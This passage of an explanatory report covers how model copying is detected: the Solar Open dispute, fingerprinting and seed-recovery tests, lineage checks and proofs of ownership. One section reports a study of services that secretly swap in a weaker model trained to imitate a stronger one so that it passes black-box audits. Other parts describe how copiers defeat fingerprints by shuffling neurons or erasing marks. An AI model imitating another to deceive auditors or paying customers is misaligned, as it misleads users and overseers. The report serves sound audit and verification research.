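The next day, Upstage held a public session in Seoul for about 70 people from industry and government, and about 2,000 more watched online, Digital Today reported. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). He argued correctly that independent models naturally have high cosine similarity in their gains.

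Two of Kim's other arguments were weaker. He said that the disputed gains make up about 0.0004% of the model and that the rest is completely different from other models. The percentage is right, but it is not evidence about the other weights. He also said that Solar Open shares only 80,000 of its 196,000 vocabulary entries, or 41%, with the other model. But those 80,000 entries are over half of the other model's vocabulary of about 150,000, and someone who copies a model can replace its tokenizer.

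The training records were better evidence, because a copier would struggle to produce a consistent series of checkpoints from random weights to the released model.

Ko apologised on 3 January, saying he had thought it right to raise the matter quickly, before further internal checks. The science minister, Baek Kyung-hoon, praised the open debate. According to KoreaTechDesk, the ministry still planned another verification before its evaluation in mid-January. Yoo (2026) wrote in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the episode had opened a wider debate about public funding for homegrown models.

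Sionic AI's low correlation refutes the original argument but does not prove that Solar Open is independent. A copier who re-ordered the hidden state would also re-order the gains, which would bring the correlation close to zero. According to the revised analysis, the gains alone cannot settle the question. It recommends HuRef and REEF, though REEF also gives some independent models high scores.

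### Matching replies without shared weights

Ko could have avoided the mistake by testing a few independent models first. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, build this step into their method, PROSE. The developer picks one subject, such as medicine, and trains a model to phrase the conclusions of its answers on that subject according to secret patterns of meaning. The wording can vary as long as the relations between the ideas stay the same. To check a suspect model, the developer asks it M new questions and counts the answers that follow a secret pattern.

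Unmarked models sometimes follow a pattern by accident. From tests on such models, Sun and colleagues estimated that this happens in at most 2.95% of answers (p₀). To keep the false positive rate for a whole model at or below α, they require more matches than

M × p₀ + √((M/2) × ln(1/α))

With 100 questions and α = 0.001, the threshold is 2.95 + 18.58 = 21.5, rounded up to 22, so the suspect model must give at least 23 matching answers. This is stricter than necessary, since the binomial formula used earlier for planted replies gives a false positive rate below 0.001 with ten matches. Both calculations assume that the matches are independent.

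Passing this threshold rules out coincidence but does not prove that the models share weights. Sun and colleagues also trained student models on a marked model's answers. A student passed the ownership threshold even when only 5% of its training data came from the marked subject, although distillation copies no weights. This helps developers who want to detect distillation, but it also leaves distillation as a possible explanation when someone is accused of copying the weights.

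Someone may also deliberately train a model to imitate another model's replies. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, studied services that charge for a strong model but secretly run a weaker one. They found that weaker models trained to imitate a stronger one could consistently pass representative black-box tests at low cost while remaining useful to customers.

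Mathematical analysis suggests that, in a simplified setting, a small model with light fine-tuning cannot imitate a larger model on every input, so a thorough enough audit would expose it. But customers pay for every question and tend to use simple classifiers, so imitation can still succeed. A match based on natural replies is therefore weak evidence of identity whenever the operator gains from passing the test. In principle, the same imitation could also make an independent model look like a copy.

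### Tests for a shared random start

Similar training data can make two models alike in their replies and internal representations, but it cannot give them the same random starting weights. Zhu and colleagues' *Independence Tests for Language Models* therefore asks whether two models started from separately drawn random numbers. Its basic test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are.
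2. Shuffle the neurons of one model T times, without changing what it computes, and measure the similarity each time.
3. Count the shuffled copies that score at least as high as the real model (r), and compute

p = (r + 1) / (T + 1)

If none of 999 copies with shuffled neurons scores as high as the real model, p is 1/1,000. Random starting weights have no preferred order, and ordinary training treats all neurons alike. If the models are independent, the real order is therefore no more likely to score highest than any shuffled one, which gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance. This is true even if both developers used identical training data.

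A copier can defeat the basic test by shuffling the neurons, because the real pair then scores no higher than the shuffled ones. Zhu and colleagues have a second test for this case. In most current models, each feed-forward neuron has two sets of incoming weights, which move together when someone shuffles the neurons. The test pairs up the two models' neurons twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. If a copier has put three neurons in the order 3, 1, 2, both pairings should show that order. For independent models, the pairings should agree only by chance. Unlike the basic test, this one does not give p-values with an exact mathematical guarantee.

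*SeedPrints* (2025) looks for traces of a model's random initialization in the tokens it favours. *Transformers Are Born Biased* helps to explain why even an untrained model favours some tokens. The model's random feed-forward layers pull the hidden states of different texts closer together, and a second effect strengthens this by pulling the tokens within each text towards a shared direction. The model scores the possible next tokens by multiplying the hidden state by a fixed matrix. If all hidden states point in roughly the same direction, the same tokens get high scores whatever the text, and the random seed used for initialization determines which tokens these are.

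*SeedPrints* reports that such preferences remain stable and measurable throughout training in models built like Llama and Qwen. The method also works early in pretraining. According to the version presented at ICLR 2026, other fingerprints are unreliable at that stage because they depend on features that emerge only after a lot of training. Zhang and Goldstein list two restrictions: the investigator has to run both models, and the method cannot compare models with different tokenizers.

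These tests can show that two models started from the same random weights, but not that one developer took the other's trained weights, because both developers may have used the same seed. An investigator who could reconstruct the starting weights could subtract them from both models and compare the changes from training. If those changes also matched closely, inheritance from a trained model would be a much better explanation than a shared seed.

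### Recovering the seed and the chip

Researchers can now reconstruct the starting weights of some large models. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* used traces of these weights to infer which type of chip had generated them. Unemployment Labs is a nonprofit led by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher.

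A chip fills a large weight matrix with random numbers by dividing the work among many parallel threads. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that the seed gives each thread a fixed list of numbers, while the number of threads determines where those numbers go. Suppose thread A has the list 5, 1, 8, thread B has 3, 9, 2, and thread C has 7, 4, 6. The threads take turns to fill six weights:

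- With threads A and B, the weights are 5, 3, 1, 9, 8, 2.
- With threads A, B and C, they are 5, 3, 7, 1, 9, 4.

The seed is the same, but only the first two weights agree. On these chips, a large enough job uses 2,048 threads per processing unit, so the thread count indicates the type of chip.

| Chip | Processing units | Threads | Models that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100 SXM, H200 or H800) | 132 | 270,336 | DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and K2.5, MiniMax-M2.7, Ling-3.0-flash |
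| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200 or B300) | 148 | 303,104 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (GB200 or GB300) | 152 | 311,296 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, Ling-3.1-flash |

Training overwrites most of the starting weights but leaves some almost untouched, such as the embeddings of tokens that never appeared in the training text. The overwritten weights keep a faint statistical relation to their starting values. The researchers tried different combinations of seed and thread count, picked the one that best reproduced these traces, and tested it on weights they had not used in the search. They also generated the starting weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 on real Blackwell chips and confirmed the match.

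Unemployment Labs calculates that, in a search through about 6 trillion combinations, the best chance match should be about eight standard deviations above the average. The strongest result for each of the six Blackwell models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. This is a useful check on other kinds of error, but it is still compatible with an error rate of up to 12% (at 95% confidence).

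Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, and the researchers think it may be Kimi K3 with further training. Kimi K2.7-Code has the older Hopper-era weights but contains a small part created on a B200 or B300, so different parts of one model can have different origins.

According to Unemployment Labs, the traces show which chips created the starting weights, which is evidence, but not proof, that the same chips did the training. The traces do not show where the chips were, how the developers got access to them, or whether anyone broke export rules. Owen notes that Chinese companies can rent Blackwell systems in data centres abroad, and that TechCrunch went further than the original report by stating that the developers had trained the models on restricted chips.

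AMD's MI300X chip can produce the same thread counts in an unusual configuration. The researchers ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by checking 377 weights for which the two makers' chips give slightly different results. The published weights matched NVIDIA's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but the researchers consider AMD very unlikely because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster this way. The four Chinese developers and NVIDIA do not appear to have replied publicly.

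### Cisco's lineage checks and the direction of copying

Showing that two models share an origin does not establish which came first. Duplicated layers sometimes reveal the order, as they did for SOLAR-10.7B and Mistral-7B, but investigators usually need documents to determine it.

Cisco, which sells security products, checks the lineage of models and compares the problem to that of software supply chains, where a program's publisher may not have written all of its components. A software package can come with a list of its components, but a model's dependencies are hidden in its weights. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether two fingerprints could detect such dependencies in NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA's documentation states that some of these started from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own weights.

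Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares weights, while the fingerprint from the company VAIL analyses the scores a model gives to possible next tokens for fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of its nearest neighbours in a catalogue were Qwen models, using the nearest 15 for Cisco's method and the nearest 100 for VAIL's.

| Starting weights | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL |
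|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Share expected by chance | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both fingerprints put the three groups in the documented order. When the researchers randomly reassigned the models to the groups 100,000 times, an ordering this strong almost never appeared (p = 0.00001 for Cisco's method and 0.00002 for VAIL's).

These averages would be weak evidence about any single model. With Cisco's method, a Nemotron model that started from Qwen had about three Qwen models among its 15 nearest neighbours, compared with about two expected by chance. Across all 37 Nemotron models in Cisco's catalogue, the excess was too small to be conclusive.

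The two methods give different results for the models with NVIDIA's own starting weights. These models' weights are no closer to Qwen's than chance would predict, but their outputs are closer. This may be because NVIDIA used Qwen models to generate some of its training data, which could pass on behaviour without any copying of weights. Chang and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they warn that similar designs, tokenizers or training goals could have the same effect.

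The researchers use NVIDIA's documents, not the scores, to determine which model came from which. They treat a fingerprint as a signal that can support or cast doubt on a stated lineage, and suggest that buyers could ask for a "model bill of materials", a list of the models and data that went into a product. Their definition of provenance is wider than the one used here because it includes formal distillation. Two companies that define descent differently could therefore give different answers about the same pair of models.

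### Who made the source model

An accuser who has shown that the suspect model came from the source model must still prove that they own the source model. Xiong and colleagues, who developed iSeal, argue that intrinsic fingerprints cannot prove ownership, because anyone with access to a model can extract its fingerprint and claim to be the owner. In their view, only a fingerprint planted during training links a model to its owner, because nobody else knows the secret.

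An intrinsic fingerprint, such as a HuRef picture or an MDIR match, describes a relation between two models but not who trained either of them. A planted fingerprint identifies whoever planted it, but that person may not have trained the model, because a thief can plant a new fingerprint in a stolen model. iSeal's 32-digit keys make it practically impossible for two people to receive the same key, but they do not stop someone from registering a model that belongs to somebody else.

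If both sides have planted a fingerprint, comparing the two versions may help show who copied whom. Suppose company A marks its model, and thief B steals a copy and adds a second mark. B's version carries both marks, while A's carries only A's. If A had copied B's model, A's version should also contain B's mark. The argument fails if B erases A's mark with a method such as *MEraser*. Each version then carries only its holder's mark, and the dispute depends on who had the model first.

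A dated commitment can show that a developer had a model by a certain date. Before releasing or sharing the model, the developer publishes a hash of the weights, the secret key and any triggers somewhere with a reliable date. In a dispute, the developer gives the original files to a judge, who recomputes the hash. The commitment identifies only those exact files, so a fingerprint is still needed to link them to an altered copy.

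A commitment proves that somebody had the files on a certain date, not that they created them. An employee who leaked the weights could publish a hash of them before the company did. Committing to the training process makes such a false claim harder. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose protocols a developer can use to convince others what data produced a model. The developer can commit to the random seed in advance and reveal it later, so that a verifier can generate the same starting weights and check the saved training records against them.

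The date is essential here too, because Unemployment Labs recovered seeds from published weights. Producing the right seed after a model's release therefore no longer proves that whoever produces it trained the model. Reconstructing intermediate checkpoints is harder because it would require the original data and nearly as much computation as the original training.

Public records often make special commitments unnecessary for openly released models. Model-sharing sites record upload dates, and other people download and discuss a popular model within hours. Secret models have no such record, and a company that keeps its weights private may be unwilling to show them to an accuser. Xiong and colleagues warn that letting anyone with a claim inspect the weights would encourage people to make false claims in order to steal them.

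Zeng, Zhou and colleagues deal with this problem in *HuRef* by adding a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The company keeps its weights secret and publishes its HuRef picture with a proof that it made the picture from those weights by the correct procedure. Outsiders can check the proof and compare the picture with those of other models.

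The proof stops a company from disguising a copied model by presenting another model's picture, provided outsiders can also confirm that the company's service uses the weights in question. It does not establish ownership, because a thief can truthfully prove that a picture came from stolen weights, and that picture will match the real owner's. Only dates or training records can show which of the two trained the model.

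### Permission and legal disputes

A proven copy may still be lawful. INTELLECT-3 matches GLM-4.5-Air almost perfectly, and its developer, Prime Intellect, released it as a fine-tune of that model. A match like that could have disqualified Solar Open from the Korean programme, which required training from scratch. That rule governs eligibility for public support, and a developer could break it without infringing anyone's copyright.

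Comparing models' weights cannot show whether a company followed the licence for code it reused. Critics also accused Upstage of manipulating the licence of another model's source code. Kim replied that Upstage had used parts of an open-source codebase from Hugging Face, which the Apache 2.0 licence allows, and had since corrected the wording to credit the source accurately. Huawei faced a similar accusation over Pangu.

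The disputes over Llama3-V, Pangu and Solar Open took place in public, and none of the accounts cited here describes a court ruling on a fingerprint. These disputes therefore offer little guidance on how a judge would treat an MDIR p-value or a planted reply.

Xiong and colleagues assume that a judge would see only the suspect model's replies. A court might instead appoint a neutral expert to examine both sets of weights in confidence, so neither side would receive the other's model. The expert could record hashes of both files at the start, so that neither side could swap them unnoticed, and fix the method and threshold before computing any scores. Running the same test on several independent models with a similar design would show the court what scores to expect from unrelated models.
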